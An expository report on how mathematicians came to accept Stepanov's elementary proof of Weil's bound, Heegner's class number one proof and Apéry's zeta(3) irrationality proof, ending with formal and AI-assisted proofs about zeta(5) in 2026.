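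The bound comes from a simple fact about polynomials. A polynomial has a zero of order *l* at 2 if (*x* − 2)^*l* divides it. If a non-zero polynomial of degree *D* has a zero of order *l* at each of *n* places, then *n* is at most *D*/*l*, since each of these zeros contributes *l* to the degree.

Zeros of order 1 give too weak a bound. The polynomial *f*(*x*)^((*p*−1)/2) − 1 is zero at every good *x*, but if *f* is a cubic, its degree is 3(*p* − 1)/2, which is more than *p*, the total number of values. Stepanov needed a polynomial with zeros of high order *l* at the good values and a degree only slightly above *l* × *p*/2. Dividing the degree by *l* also shrinks the excess, so it bounds the number of good values by *p*/2 plus a small error.

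To get such a polynomial, one writes down a template with unknown coefficients:

*R*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)^*l* × the sum, for *j* from 0 to *J* − 1, of (*A*ⱼ(*x*) + *f*(*x*)^((*p*−1)/2) · *B*ⱼ(*x*)) · *x*^(*jp*)

The *A*ⱼ and *B*ⱼ are polynomials of degree below about *p*/2. *R* has large degree, but at a good *x*, *f*(*x*)^((*p*−1)/2) = 1 and *x*^*p* = *x*, so *x*^(*jp*) = *x*^*j*. Apart from the factor in front, *R* therefore has the same values at every good *x* as a polynomial of much lower degree. If all the coefficients of that polynomial are zero, *R* is zero at every good *x*, whichever values are good.

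A zero of order *l* also requires the first *l* − 1 derivatives to be zero. Ordinary derivatives work badly here because the derivative of *x*^*p*, *p* · *x*^(*p*−1), is always zero in this field. Hanson uses Hasse derivatives, a modified kind under which *x*^*p* behaves like a constant for the first *p* − 1 orders. The same reduction to low degree then works for each derivative, and the factor *f*(*x*)^*l* keeps a power of *f* in front.

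There are about *J* × *p* unknown coefficients, and the *l* conditions give about *l* × *p*/2 equations. Once *J* is a little more than *l*/2, there are more unknowns than equations, so the equations have a solution in which the unknowns are not all zero.

The pieces of *R* could still cancel and leave the zero polynomial. Hanson shows that this can happen only if *f* is the square of another polynomial. The theorem has to exclude that case anyway, because if *f* = *h*² then *y* = *h*(*x*) and *y* = −*h*(*x*) are solutions for every *x*, which gives about 2*p* points.

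With *l* of about √*p*/2, dividing degree by order shows that at most *p*/2 + 4*d*√*p* values of *x* are good, where *d* is the degree of *f*. The same argument gives an upper bound on the number of values for which *f*(*x*) is not a square. Since there are only *p* values in all, this gives a lower bound on the number for which *f*(*x*) is a square. The number of solutions is therefore within 8*d*√*p* of *p*.

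For a cubic this error is 24√*p*, twelve times the bound in Weil's theorem, and for *p* below 576 it is larger than *p*. But a rough bound is enough if it holds with the same constant over all the larger fields with *q*^*n* elements. If one of the numbers *a* in the formula for *N*ₙ had absolute value above √*q*, its powers would eventually outgrow any constant times √(*q*^*n*). The numbers come in pairs whose product is *q*, so none can be below √*q* either. They therefore all have absolute value √*q*, and the sharp bound follows. The 1969 paper covered only prime fields, and Stepanov and Wolfgang Schmidt later extended the method to other finite fields.

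### Bombieri's version

Enrico Bombieri presented a shorter proof for all curves at the Bourbaki seminar in 1973. His *Counting points on curves over finite fields* (1974) is eight pages long. Stepanov explains in *An Elementary Method in Algebraic Number Theory* that Bombieri simplified the method by not insisting on explicit constructions. Instead of polynomials in *x*, he used functions on the curve, and he relied on the Riemann–Roch theorem to know how many independent ones there are. On a curve of genus 1, for example, the functions that can become infinite only at one chosen point, to order at most *m*, are the linear combinations of *m* independent functions.

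Schoof (2003) gives a four-page proof along Bombieri's lines, and it is short enough to try on the example. Over the field with 25 elements the curve has 27 points. To bound that number without knowing it, take the point at infinity as the chosen point and proceed as follows:

1. Choose 4 independent functions *u* of order at most 4 and 7 independent functions *v* of order at most 7. Form every combination of the 28 products *u*⁵*v*²⁵.
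2. At each point to be counted, *v*²⁵ = *v*. The combination therefore has the same value there as the one with *u*⁵*v* in place of *u*⁵*v*²⁵, whose order at infinity is at most 4 × 5 + 7 = 27.
3. Functions of order at most 27 are combinations of only 27 independent ones. With 28 coefficients to choose and 27 equations, some choice that is not all zeros makes the simpler combination vanish everywhere.
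4. With the same coefficients, the original combination is zero at every counted point except infinity. It is not zero everywhere, because the 28 products all have different orders at infinity.
5. It is also the fifth power of another function, so each of its zeros has order at least 5.
6. Its order at infinity is at most 4 × 5 + 7 × 25 = 195, and a function on a curve has as many zeros as poles, counted with their orders. There are therefore at most 195/5 = 39 points besides infinity, or 40 in all.

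The obvious upper limit is 51, from two points for each *x* and one at infinity. Without the fivefold zeros, the argument would have given 196, which is useless because it exceeds 51. Bombieri's version gets these zeros without derivatives, since every term in the combination is already a fifth power. Schoof's general bound is *q* + (3*g* + 1)√*q* when *q* is a large enough square. Applying the same reasoning to a larger curve that covers the first gives a matching lower bound, and passing to larger fields makes the result sharp.

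### Where the square root comes from

The √*q* arises differently in Weil's and Stepanov's proofs. In Weil's, it comes from the defects of the diagonal and the graph, one of which is *q* times the other, and the exact bound, including the genus, follows at once. In Hanson's version of Stepanov's proof, it comes from choosing *l* to minimize an error. Dividing degree by order leaves an error of about 2*dl* + *dp*/*l*, and the best choice of *l* is a multiple of √*p*, which makes the error a multiple of √*p* too.

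Weil's reason was more useful for generalizing the theorem. Counting points as the fixed points of a map makes sense for equations in any number of variables, and in 1949 Weil conjectured what the counts should be. Serre called the idea truly revolutionary, and according to Milne the Weil conjectures drove much of the progress in algebraic and arithmetic geometry over the following decades. Pierre Deligne completed their proof in the 1970s. Milne also quotes Serre as saying that none of the elementary proofs for curves shows that Artin's L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, are polynomials, a result Weil had announced in the same three-page note.

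Stepanov's proof is much easier to learn, and mathematicians have absorbed it, in this report's sense. Lichtman (2020) describes it as whittled down over the decades to a "5 page gem" that uses only elementary properties of polynomials. STAGE's *The Bombieri-Stepanov approach to the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields* (2020) announces a learning seminar talk that presents the proof as a case of the polynomial method, a general technique that mathematicians now use on many counting problems.

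But being easy to check doesn't make the proof more illuminating. *Algebraic combinatorial geometry* (2013) notes that removing even more of the geometry and working with ordinary polynomials gives a proof that is more elementary but "perhaps also more opaque". In the example above, the crucial function exists because 28 is more than 27, and the proof never shows what the function looks like.

Stepanov's method can also prove results that Weil's theorem cannot. Stepanov notes that Harold Stark and others used it to get better bounds than Weil's for some curves over prime fields, and that explicit constructions can give stronger results than general theory. *Algebraic combinatorial geometry* describes the problem of counting the numbers *x* that satisfy both *x*^*m* = *a* and (*x* − 1)^*m* = *b*. Either equation alone can have up to *m* solutions, but a version of Stepanov's argument shows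 that at most a constant times *m*^(2/3) numbers satisfy both.

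## Heegner's rejected proof of the class number one theorem

Kurt Heegner published a nearly complete proof of the class number one theorem in 1952, but readers couldn't see how it worked, and most concluded that it was wrong. Readers of Weil's 1940 note, by contrast, could see his idea and were waiting for him to justify it. No one read Heegner's paper carefully until after he had died and other people had proved the theorem again.

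### Gauss's list

An imaginary quadratic field consists of the numbers *a* + *b*√−*d*, where *a* and *b* are any rational numbers and *d* is a particular positive whole number not divisible by any square above 1. Each field has its own integers, which behave much like ordinary integers but may split into primes in more than one way. With *d* = 5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and it equals 1 exactly when factorization is unique.

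Carl Friedrich Gauss studied this question in 1801, in the language of quadratic expressions in two variables, and believed that his tables were complete. Goldfeld (1985), in *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields*, gives the modern list of fields with class number one by their discriminants. The discriminant is −*d* if *d* leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and −4*d* otherwise. The nine are

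−3, −4, −7, −8, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163.

The class number one theorem is that there are no others.

The last entry explains why *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, a pattern Leonhard Euler noticed in 1772. Let ω = (1 + √−163)/2, which is an integer of the field with discriminant −163. Then *n*² + *n* + 41 is the product of *n* + ω and its mirror image. More generally, multiplying *x* + *y*ω by its mirror image gives *x*² + *xy* + 41*y*², which number theorists call its norm. The norm is a perfect square if *y* = 0 and at least 41 otherwise, so no prime below 41 is a norm.

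If *n*² + *n* + 41 were composite for some *n* up to 39, some prime *p* below 41 would divide it, because its value is at most 1,601, which is less than 41². This *p* would divide the product of *n* + ω and its complex conjugate without dividing either factor. Under unique factorization, that can happen only if *p* is the product of two numbers of norm *p*, and no such numbers exist. At *n* = 40 the formula gives 41², which ends the run of primes.

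In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that at most one field was missing from the list, but they could not exclude it. Goldfeld notes that a tenth field would have made the generalized Riemann hypothesis false, so the theorem Alpöge released in 2026 rules it out too. The question was still open in the 1950s, when Heegner was telling people that he had solved it.

### Heegner's argument

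Heegner was born in Berlin in 1893 and took a doctorate at Jena in 1920 on a type of radio transmitter. *Kurt Heegner*, a web page about his inventions, reproduces a note in which the electronics company Telefunken complained that he had talked unclearly, "as always". In 1941 the company nevertheless agreed to pay him 10,000 Reichsmarks for the use of a patent. Birch and Goldfeld both describe him as a schoolteacher, but Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, describes a private scholar who never held a university post, and remarks that people told some very imaginative stories about him because they lacked facts. After the war he was poor, and around 1950 he fell seriously ill, probably from a stroke.

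Heegner (1952), in *Diophantische Analysis und Modulfunktionen*, first addressed another old problem, that of finding which whole numbers are areas of right-angled triangles with rational sides. The number 5 is one, since the right-angled triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has area 5. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves remainder 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is also the area of such a triangle. Near the end he turned abruptly to Gauss's list.

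Both parts rely on modular functions, which are functions on the upper half of the complex plane that keep their values under a large family of transformations. The basic one, *j*, has the same value at *z*, *z* + 1 and −1/*z*. Each imaginary quadratic field corresponds to a point of the plane, and the value of *j* there is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients whose degree is the class number, so if the class number is 1, the value is a whole number. For the field with discriminant −163 it is −640,320³, and as a result *e* to the power π√163 is within a trillionth of the whole number 640,320³ + 744.

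Whenever 3 doesn't divide the discriminant, the cube root of *j*, call it γ, is a whole number as well. Heegner then used functions from *Algebra*, a textbook by the nineteenth-century mathematician Heinrich Weber. Booher, in *Modular Curves and the Class Number One Problem*, explains these functions and presents a modernized argument. In modern terms, the core of it goes as follows:

1. Let *f* be the value of Weber's main function at √−*d*, and let *t* = −2/*f*². Weber's formulas imply that *t*⁴ is a root of *x*³ − γ*x* − 16 = 0.
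2. Suppose that *t* itself is a root of a cubic *t*³ + *at*² + *bt* + 2 = 0 with whole-number coefficients. From *a* and *b* one can work out the cubic for *t*⁴.
3. The cubic in step 1 has no *x*² term. Setting that term to zero gives (*a*² − 2*b*)² = 2(*b*² − 4*a*), which forces *a* and *b* to be even.
4. With *X* = −*a*/2 and *Y* = (*b* − *a*²)/2, the equation becomes *Y*² = 2*X*(*X*³ + 1).

This equation has only six solutions in whole numbers. Each gives a value of γ, through *z* = 2(*X*² + *Y*) and γ = −4*z*(*z*³ + 4), and each value of γ belongs to one field:

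| *X* | *Y* | *z* | γ | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | −96 | −19 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −32 | −11 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | −5,280 | −67 |
| 2 | −6 | −4 | −960 | −43 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | −640,320 | −163 |

The argument covers discriminants that leave remainder 5 when divided by 8. For the other discriminants, unique factorization would require a number of norm 2, and none exists when the discriminant is below −8. That leaves only −4, −7 and −8, which bring the total to nine.

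### Why specialists set it aside

The weak point is the supposition in step 2. Patterson (2011), reviewing Heegner's paper under its English title, *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, explains that Heegner worked with two functions, corresponding to −*a*/2 and *b*/2 here. He simply stated that they take whole-number values at the points in question. He seems to have thought this routine, but it was the main obstacle for his readers.

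The two reviews published at the time were little help. Bruno Schoeneberg summarized the result in the German reviewing journal *Zentralblatt* in 1954 and said he found the proofs incomprehensible in several places. The American review, which Goldfeld quotes, reported the theorem as proved. According to Patterson's review, neither reviewer made a great effort to follow the details.

Specialists came to believe that the proof depended on a statement Weber had conjectured but not proved. Weber conjectured that *f* itself lies in a certain field, which has degree 3 over the original one when the class number is 1. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, calls the claim that Heegner's class number proof needed this "absolutely false". Heegner needed only *f*² for Gauss's list, as step 1 shows, but he used the conjecture elsewhere in the paper, which may be how the mistake arose.

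Anyone could have found this out by reading Weber. But modular functions had been out of fashion for half a century, and Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, thinks that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's *Algebra* well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. Birch calls Heegner's paper amateurish and rather mystical in style. It was written in difficult German with obsolete terms, so other mathematicians relied on a few German experts to judge it.

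The experts also had good reason to be cautious, because the older literature on this subject contained mistakes. *On the History of Hilbert's Twelfth Problem* (Schappacher 1998) describes a false conjecture by David Hilbert that went uncorrected for 14 years because of his authority. Heegner was the first to base a solution to an open problem on the full theory, so readers had to ask whether the theory was sound enough to support it. Patterson thinks the experts might still have tried harder with the proof if it had come from an established colleague.

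### Baker, Stark and the return to Heegner

Harold Stark came across Heegner's paper in 1963, while working on the same problem for his doctoral thesis. That year, participants at a conference in Boulder, Colorado, which Stark did not attend, reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. Stark calls this fortunate for him, if not for mathematics, since he could graduate in 1964. By then he had shown that a tenth discriminant would have to exceed 10 to the power ten million in absolute value. Heegner died at the end of January 1965.

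Alan Baker published a proof in 1966 that uses lower bounds on how close certain nonzero combinations of logarithms can come to zero. Such a bound limits the size of a tenth discriminant, which reduces the problem to a finite computation. Stark later found that an existing result about two logarithms would have been enough, so the Soviet mathematicians Alexander Gelfond and Yuri Linnik could have settled the question in 1949, before Heegner's paper.

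Stark's own proof, which appeared in 1967, left no doubt that the list was complete. It begins with a classical formula that he could prove from scratch, which let him avoid the distrusted theory, and it ends with the same equations as Heegner's. Goldfeld calls the two proofs very similar and Booher calls them equivalent. Stark disagrees, and invites anyone who thinks so to read both papers. His disagreement is reasonable, because he derives the equations differently, and Heegner's derivation was the part people had doubted.

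Stark's success sent people back to the 1952 paper. Bryan Birch, an English number theorist, first saw it in 1966, having heard that it was wrong. As far as he could tell, its results followed from Weber, but to be sure he had to read Weber's *Algebra*, and his German was poor. By the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right. Max Deuring filled the supposed gap in a 1968 paper, and Stark did so in 1969 in *On the "gap" in a theorem of Heegner*. Deuring, Birch and Stark all showed that an argument about fields could justify the whole-number values without analysing Heegner's obscure functions. The repair did not change Heegner's strategy or his final equation.

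So mathematicians took 14 years to become certain of the theorem, and that certainty came from other proofs. They took a year or two longer to accept Heegner's proof. Birch says that it took "very much longer" to understand the method properly, perhaps until 1973.

### From Heegner's paper to the Gross–Zagier theorem

Birch wanted to understand the part about triangles. A number *m* is the area of a rational right-angled triangle exactly when the curve *y*² = *x*³ − *m*²*x* has a point with rational coordinates and *y* not zero. This is an elliptic curve, which has genus 1 like the curve in the previous section. Rational points on such curves are generally hard to find, but Heegner had produced them from values of modular functions, for infinitely many curves at once.

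Birch gradually replaced this rather miraculous construction with a general one. For a whole number *N*, the pairs (*j*(*z*), *j*(*Nz*)) trace out a curve called a modular curve. For most *z* linked to a quadratic field, the second coordinate lies in a much larger field than the first. But if *z* is a root of *NAz*² + *Bz* + *C* = 0, with whole numbers *A*, *B* and *C*, then *z* and *Nz* both have discriminant *B*² − 4*NAC*, and both coordinates lie in the same small field. Number theorists now call such points Heegner points. When the modular curve maps onto an elliptic curve, adding up the images of a full set of Heegner points gives a point over the quadratic field itself.

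Birch and Nelson Stephens computed many examples, in which the height of the Heegner point matched a formula involving the slope of an elliptic curve's L-function at *s* = 1. The L-function is a relative of ζ that encodes how many points the curve has over each finite field. The height of a rational point measures how large the numerators and denominators of its coordinates are, and it is zero only if repeatedly adding the point to itself, under the curve's addition rule, gives finitely many points. Birch told people about the formula in 1973, but he and Stephens did not publish the computations for years because they did not understand them.

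Benedict Gross took up the subject in the early 1980s. In a letter of 1 March 1982, printed in *Correspondence* (Birch and Gross, 2004), he mentioned "an amusing method" for studying Heegner points. On 9 December he wrote that he thought he had a proof of the height formula, with Don Zagier. The Gross–Zagier theorem implies that if an elliptic curve's L-function has a simple zero at *s* = 1, the Heegner point has non-zero height, so the curve has infinitely many rational points. Victor Kolyvagin then used Heegner points to extend these results. In *Heegner points, Stark-Heegner points, and values of L-series*, Darmon calls the points the key to the most decisive progress on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which relates an elliptic curve's rational points to its L-function.

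The theorem also solved Gauss's problem for every class number. Dorian Goldfeld had proved in 1976 that an elliptic curve whose L-function has a triple zero at *s* = 1 would yield a lower bound for class numbers that grows with the discriminant. Gross and Zagier found such a curve. Its L-function has a zero of odd order at *s* = 1, and its Heegner point has height zero, so the L-function's slope there is zero and the order must be at least three. In principle, a finite computation can now list all the imaginary quadratic fields with any given class number.

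### Would a formal certificate have helped?

If Heegner's 1952 paper had come with a formal proof, and people had trusted the checker, nobody could have dismissed the theorem, and Heegner would have had the credit in his lifetime. A list of the proof's assumptions, like the one Lean prints, would also have shown that it did not depend on Weber's conjecture, which the Boulder conference got wrong. This would have removed both the 14-year delay over the theorem and the extra time it took to clear Heegner's proof.

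Mathematicians were also slow to understand Heegner's method, for what seems to be a different reason. Birch says that the paper's results on triangles were clearly correct, yet mathematicians ignored them almost completely, so doubt can't have been the reason. Birch's explanation is that nobody noticed that these results contained the beginnings of a valuable new method.

This evidence is not conclusive, because few people cared about the triangles, whereas Gauss's problem was famous. Stark's proof brought readers to Heegner's paper within a year, and a certificate might have done the same in 1952. But those readers would have had much less to work with. Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer did not have their conjecture ready until around 1962, and Weil persuaded them to concentrate on modular curves only in the later 1960s. In 1966 the best book on the arithmetic of modular functions was still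 Weber's. A certificate would probably have started the work sooner, but people would still have needed some of the 21 years between the paper and Birch's date of 1973 to build the theory.

*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (Kimura, October 2026) uses Lean to prove a result about such fields, starting from inequalities in OpenAI's formal proof that L-functions have no zeros very close to 1. This approach does not use Heegner's modular functions. In the same month, *CM fibers of Shimura parametrizations* (Geng, 2026) used the Gross–Zagier formula to give thirteen new proofs of the class number one theorem, one for each of thirteen elliptic curves.

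## Apéry's proof that zeta(3) is irrational

In 1978 the French mathematician Roger Apéry presented a proof that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … (about 1.2020569), is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. His proof met nearly as much disbelief as Heegner's had in 1952, but other mathematicians began checking it at once and finished in about two months.

Euler showed that ζ at every positive even number is a fraction times a power of π, as with ζ(2) = π²/6, and all those values are irrational. Nobody has a comparable formula for ζ at the odd numbers, and before Apéry nobody had proved any of the odd values irrational.

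### The lecture at Luminy

Apéry was 61 and not especially well known when he spoke at a number theory conference at Luminy, near Marseille, on 22 June 1978. In *A Proof that Euler Missed*, a report first published in 1979, the Australian mathematician Alfred van der Poorten (1997) recalls that most people were sceptical beforehand and that the lecture pushed them towards "rank disbelief". Anyone who listened casually, or had no French, seemed to hear only "a sequence of unlikely assertions". The Dutch number theorist Frits Beukers, then at the start of his career, was also there, and in *Consequences of Apéry's work on ζ(3)* (Beukers 2003) he describes his state afterwards as "utter confusion".

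Someone reportedly asked Apéry where his formulas came from, and he replied that they "grow in my garden" (Leibtag, Barkan and colleagues, 2026, *New Directions in Irrationality*). According to Scientific American's *Mysterious Constant That Makes Mathematicians Despair*, some people left, while one listener tried a formula on a calculator.

Henri Cohen, Hendrik Lenstra and van der Poorten suspected that Apéry was right. With help from Don Zagier, they put together a thorough proof in two months, according to *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote, 2021). Cohen presented the proof on 18 August, and Apéry then explained where some of his ideas came from. Apéry published only a sketch.

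It probably helped that Apéry's claims were about explicit lists of numbers. A sceptic could compute the first few terms and see that they behaved as he said, whereas testing Heegner's paper meant learning a theory that had gone out of fashion.

### Fractions that come too close

Apéry's proof relies on a limit to how closely one fraction can approach another. If *p*/*q* and *a*/*b* are different fractions, they differ by at least 1/(*qb*), because their difference is (*pb* − *aq*)/(*qb*) and its numerator is a non-zero whole number. So if a number equals *p*/*q*, then *b* times its distance from any other fraction *a*/*b* is at least 1/*q*. If some sequence of fractions makes this product shrink towards zero without reaching it, the number must be irrational. For √2, the fractions 7/5, 17/12 and 41/29 give products of about 0.071, 0.029 and 0.012.

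The obvious fractions for ζ(3) are not nearly good enough to prove that it is irrational. The first ten terms of its series add up to about 1.1975, which is off by about 0.0045, and the denominator of that sum is already 16,003,008,000. The error multiplied by the denominator is about 72 million.

Apéry's fractions come from a recurrence, a rule that produces each number in a list from the two before it:

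(*n* + 1)³ *u*(*n* + 1) = (34*n*³ + 51*n*² + 27*n* + 5) *u*(*n*) − *n*³ *u*(*n* − 1)

Apéry used the rule to generate two lists, *a* starting with 1 and 5 and *c* starting with 0 and 6. For *a*, setting *n* = 1 gives 8*u*(2) = 117 × 5 − 1 = 584, so the next number is 73.

| *n* | *a* | *c* | *c*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 73 | 351/4 | 1.20205… |
| 3 | 1445 | 62531/36 | 1.2020569… |

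The last ratio is 62531/52020, which differs from ζ(3) by about two billionths.

One unlikely feature of the rule is that the *a* column contains only whole numbers, even though the rule divides by (*n* + 1)³ at every step. If the column started with 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 5, the next number would be 467/8. Apéry's formula for *a* explains this, because it gives each term as a sum of whole numbers. For *n* = 2 the sum is 1 + 36 + 36 = 73.

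The *c* column does contain fractions, but their denominators all divide *l*³, where *l* is the smallest number that 1, 2, 3, …, *n* all divide. For *n* = 3, *l* is 6, and the denominator, 36, divides 216. The prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to any point, implies that *l* grows roughly like *e*^*n*, so *l*³ grows by a factor of about 20.1 per step.

The error *a*ζ(3) − *c* shrinks faster than that. For large *n* the recurrence is close to *u*(*n* + 1) = 34*u*(*n*) − *u*(*n* − 1), whose solutions either grow by a factor of 17 + 12√2, about 33.97, at each step, or shrink by a factor of 17 − 12√2, about 0.0294. Both of Apéry's lists grow, but the error, which satisfies the same recurrence, is the rare solution that shrinks, because *c*/*a* tends to ζ(3). Its first values are about 0.0103, 0.00015 and 0.000003.

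Suppose that ζ(3) = *p*/*q*. Multiplying the error by *q* and by *l*³ clears every denominator and leaves a nonzero whole number, which must be at least 1. But this number is multiplied by about 20.1 × 0.0294 = 0.59 at each step, so it eventually falls below 1, which is a contradiction. At *n* = 30, *l*³ times the error is less than 1.5 billionths, which rules out every *q* below 600 million.

### Beukers's integrals

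Cohen, Lenstra and van der Poorten had confirmed that the proof was correct, but it still looked like a lucky accident. Reyssat (1979) gave a seminar talk in Paris on Cohen and Zagier's version. Before starting the proof, he tried to clear up the "mystery" of why Apéry's numbers were good candidates at all.

Beukers had already found a much simpler proof, a few months after the lecture. It starts with the integral of −log(*xy*)/(1 − *xy*) over the square with *x* and *y* from 0 to 1, which equals 2ζ(3). Multiplying the integrand by *x* or by *y* gives 1 instead, and multiplying it by *xy* gives 2ζ(3) − 2. In general, multiplying by a polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a whole-number multiple of ζ(3) plus a fraction whose denominator divides *l*³, where *n* is now the highest power of *x* or *y*.

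To recover Apéry's first step, multiply by (1 − 2*x*)(1 − 2*y*), which is 1 − 2*x* − 2*y* + 4*xy*. The integral is then

2ζ(3) − 2 − 2 + 4(2ζ(3) − 2) = 10ζ(3) − 12,

or twice 5ζ(3) − 6, and 5 and 6 are Apéry's numbers.

For later steps Beukers used Legendre polynomials, which oscillate so much that the positive and negative parts of the integral nearly cancel. Repeated integration by parts turns the integral into one containing the *n*th power of an expression that is positive inside the region and never exceeds (√2 − 1)⁴, which is 17 − 12√2 again. The integral therefore cannot be zero, and it shrinks by a factor of at least about 34 at each step.

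Beukers's proof needs no recurrence and leaves the reader little to take on trust. Lai (2026), in *The linear independence of 1, ζ(3), and ζ(4)*, calls it perhaps the most widely known proof of the theorem, and cites 22 works with further proofs and explanations. It is what this report calls a re-derivation, though it happens to produce the same numbers as Apéry's original.

### Modular forms and an uninteresting number

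The integrals did not show where the recurrence came from. Beukers offered an answer in a paper published in 1987. He treated Apéry's numbers as the coefficients of a function,

*A*(*t*) = 1 + 5*t* + 73*t*² + 1445*t*³ + …

The recurrence then becomes a differential equation for *A*. Some changes of variable turn this into an equation that geometers already knew from studying a family of elliptic curves, each with a marked point, six copies of which add up to zero. Its solutions are modular forms, close relatives of the modular functions in Heegner's paper. Starting from that family, one can write a suitable modular form as a series in a suitable modular function and get the coefficients 1, 5, 73 and 1445 without guessing. They are whole numbers because the modular form and the modular function both have series with whole-number coefficients.

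Beukers turned this into a general way of proving numbers irrational, but found that only a few cases meet all its requirements. His experiment with the square root of *A*(*t*), whose coefficients satisfy a similar recurrence, shows the difficulty. The errors were again small enough to prove that some number was irrational, but he didn't know which one. He computed it, compared it with famous constants and found no match. Only later did he find a series for it, and he admitted that "this is not an interesting number".

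Mathematicians also began to study the numbers *a* themselves. For example, for every prime *p* ≥ 5, the term at *n* = *p* − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*³. With *p* = 5, that term is 33,001, which is 264 × 125 + 1. Beukers proved more general patterns but called one of his proofs extremely tedious and wished for a more conceptual one. In 2003 he still had no idea how to prove another pattern, which concerns the terms divisible by high powers of 5 and 11.

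### Letting a computer find the recurrence

Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote identify the crux of Apéry's own proof as showing that certain sequences satisfy the same recurrence. For the list *a*, write *F*(*n*, *k*) for the *k*th whole number in the sum for *a*, so that *F*(2, 0), *F*(2, 1) and *F*(2, 2) are 1, 36 and 36. It is enough to find another expression *G* such that, for every *n* and *k*,

(*n* + 1)³*F*(*n* + 1, *k*) − (34*n*³ + 51*n*² + 27*n* + 5)*F*(*n*, *k*) + *n*³*F*(*n* − 1, *k*) = *G*(*n*, *k*) − *G*(*n*, *k* − 1).

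When we add this up over all *k*, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave zero, and what remains on the left is the recurrence. One *G* that works is

*G*(*n*, *k*) = 4(2*n* + 1)(*k*(2*k* + 1) − (2*n* + 1)²) *F*(*n*, *k*).

At *n* = 1 the left-hand side is −108, −180 and 288 for *k* = 0, 1 and 2, and these add up to zero.

Finding *G* by hand takes ingenuity, but around 1990 Doron Zeilberger developed methods that let a computer find both the recurrence and the expression that proves it. Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote ran such programs in the computer algebra system Maple and then verified the results in the proof assistant Coq, so the proof does not rely on Maple being correct. They followed the outline of Apéry's original argument. Eberl's *The Irrationality of ζ(3)* (2025) instead formalizes Beukers's integrals in another proof assistant, Isabelle.

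No one had doubted the theorem for decades when these formal proofs appeared. Like the induction for the odd numbers, checking *G* doesn't show why such a recurrence should exist. The modular forms give a much better explanation.

### Why the method stopped at ζ(3)

Beukers and many others tried to do the same for ζ(5). Beukers wrote in 2003 that the generalizations seemed to work only through "a combination of miracles", which in practice led back to ζ(2) or ζ(3).

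Part of the difficulty is that the usual constructions for ζ(5) need *l*⁵ instead of *l*³, so the denominators grow by a factor of about 148 per step and the errors have to shrink faster than that. Many natural constructions also produce ζ(3), and small errors then give information only about a combination of the two numbers.

Mathematicians therefore proved results about groups of zeta values. Keith Ball and Tanguy Rivoal showed around 2000 that infinitely many odd zeta values are irrational, and Wadim Zudilin showed that at least one of ζ(5), ζ(7), ζ(9) and ζ(11) is. According to Lai, the best explicit fractions *p*/*q* for ζ(5), found by Francis Brown and Zudilin, came within *q*^(−0.86) of it. An exponent below −1 would have proved ζ(5) irrational.

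In October 2025 it was still not known whether ζ(5) is irrational. *Arithmetic holonomy bounds and effective Diophantine approximation* (2025) discusses two proofs that a 2-adic version of ζ(5) is irrational. In the 2-adic numbers, a number counts as small if a high power of 2 divides it. The paper notes that neither proof has any direct bearing on the ordinary ζ(5).

### ζ(5) in 2026

Aabir Fauzan of Aalto University in Finland posted a proof titled *ζ(5) is irrational* on 17 September 2026. Apéry had used expressions *ax* − *c* that are tiny at *x* = ζ(3). Fauzan uses polynomials *Q*ₙ of degree 37*n* with whole-number coefficients, whose value at ζ(5) is positive and, for large *n*, less than *e*^(−27.8*n*²). If ζ(5) were *p*/*q*, multiplying that value by *q*^(37*n*) would give a positive whole number, so the value would be at least *q*^(−37*n*). For large *n* this contradicts the upper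 bound, whatever *q* is, because *n*² outgrows any multiple of *n*.

The polynomials are determinants. A determinant is a single number or expression computed from a square table. Lai illustrates the advantage with a table of the powers 0 to *n* − 1 of the numbers 0 to *n* − 1. For *n* = 5, no prime divides every entry, yet the determinant is 288, which is divisible by 32. Fauzan filled a table with combinations *a* + *b*ζ(5) of a known kind, none of them good enough alone. If ζ(5) is a fraction, the determinant is divisible by much higher powers of primes than its entries suggest, which makes up for the denominators.

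The proof was certified quickly. Moritz Firsching had posted a Lean version by 24 September, as the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out. A month later, Hyman (2026) published one in Isabelle, in *The Irrationality of ζ(5)*. Claude models had written most of the Isabelle version in three days of work under Hyman's supervision.

Fauzan had shown that a fraction with a large denominator *b* can't come within *b*^(−260) of ζ(5). Within about three weeks, Niedbala Giraudin (2026), in *A new upper bound for the irrationality exponent of ζ(5)*, reduced the exponent from 260 to 171 by replacing two crude estimates with sharper ones, and calculated that the same method might bring it down to 140. Improving the bound this way takes a detailed understanding of where the original proof's estimates are loose.

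Fauzan's description of the preprint doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear whether a model helped, but AI certainly contributed to what followed. On 1 October Lai suggested a determinant to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked whether it could prove that no whole-number combination of 1, ζ(3) and ζ(4) is zero, except the trivial one. The model produced a complete proof in about 40 minutes. Lai checked and rewrote it, partly to understand Fauzan's method, and takes "full responsibility but no credit". OpenAI also released a formal proof that Catalan's constant, 1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …, is irrational, which people had also tried to prove by generalizing Beukers's proof.

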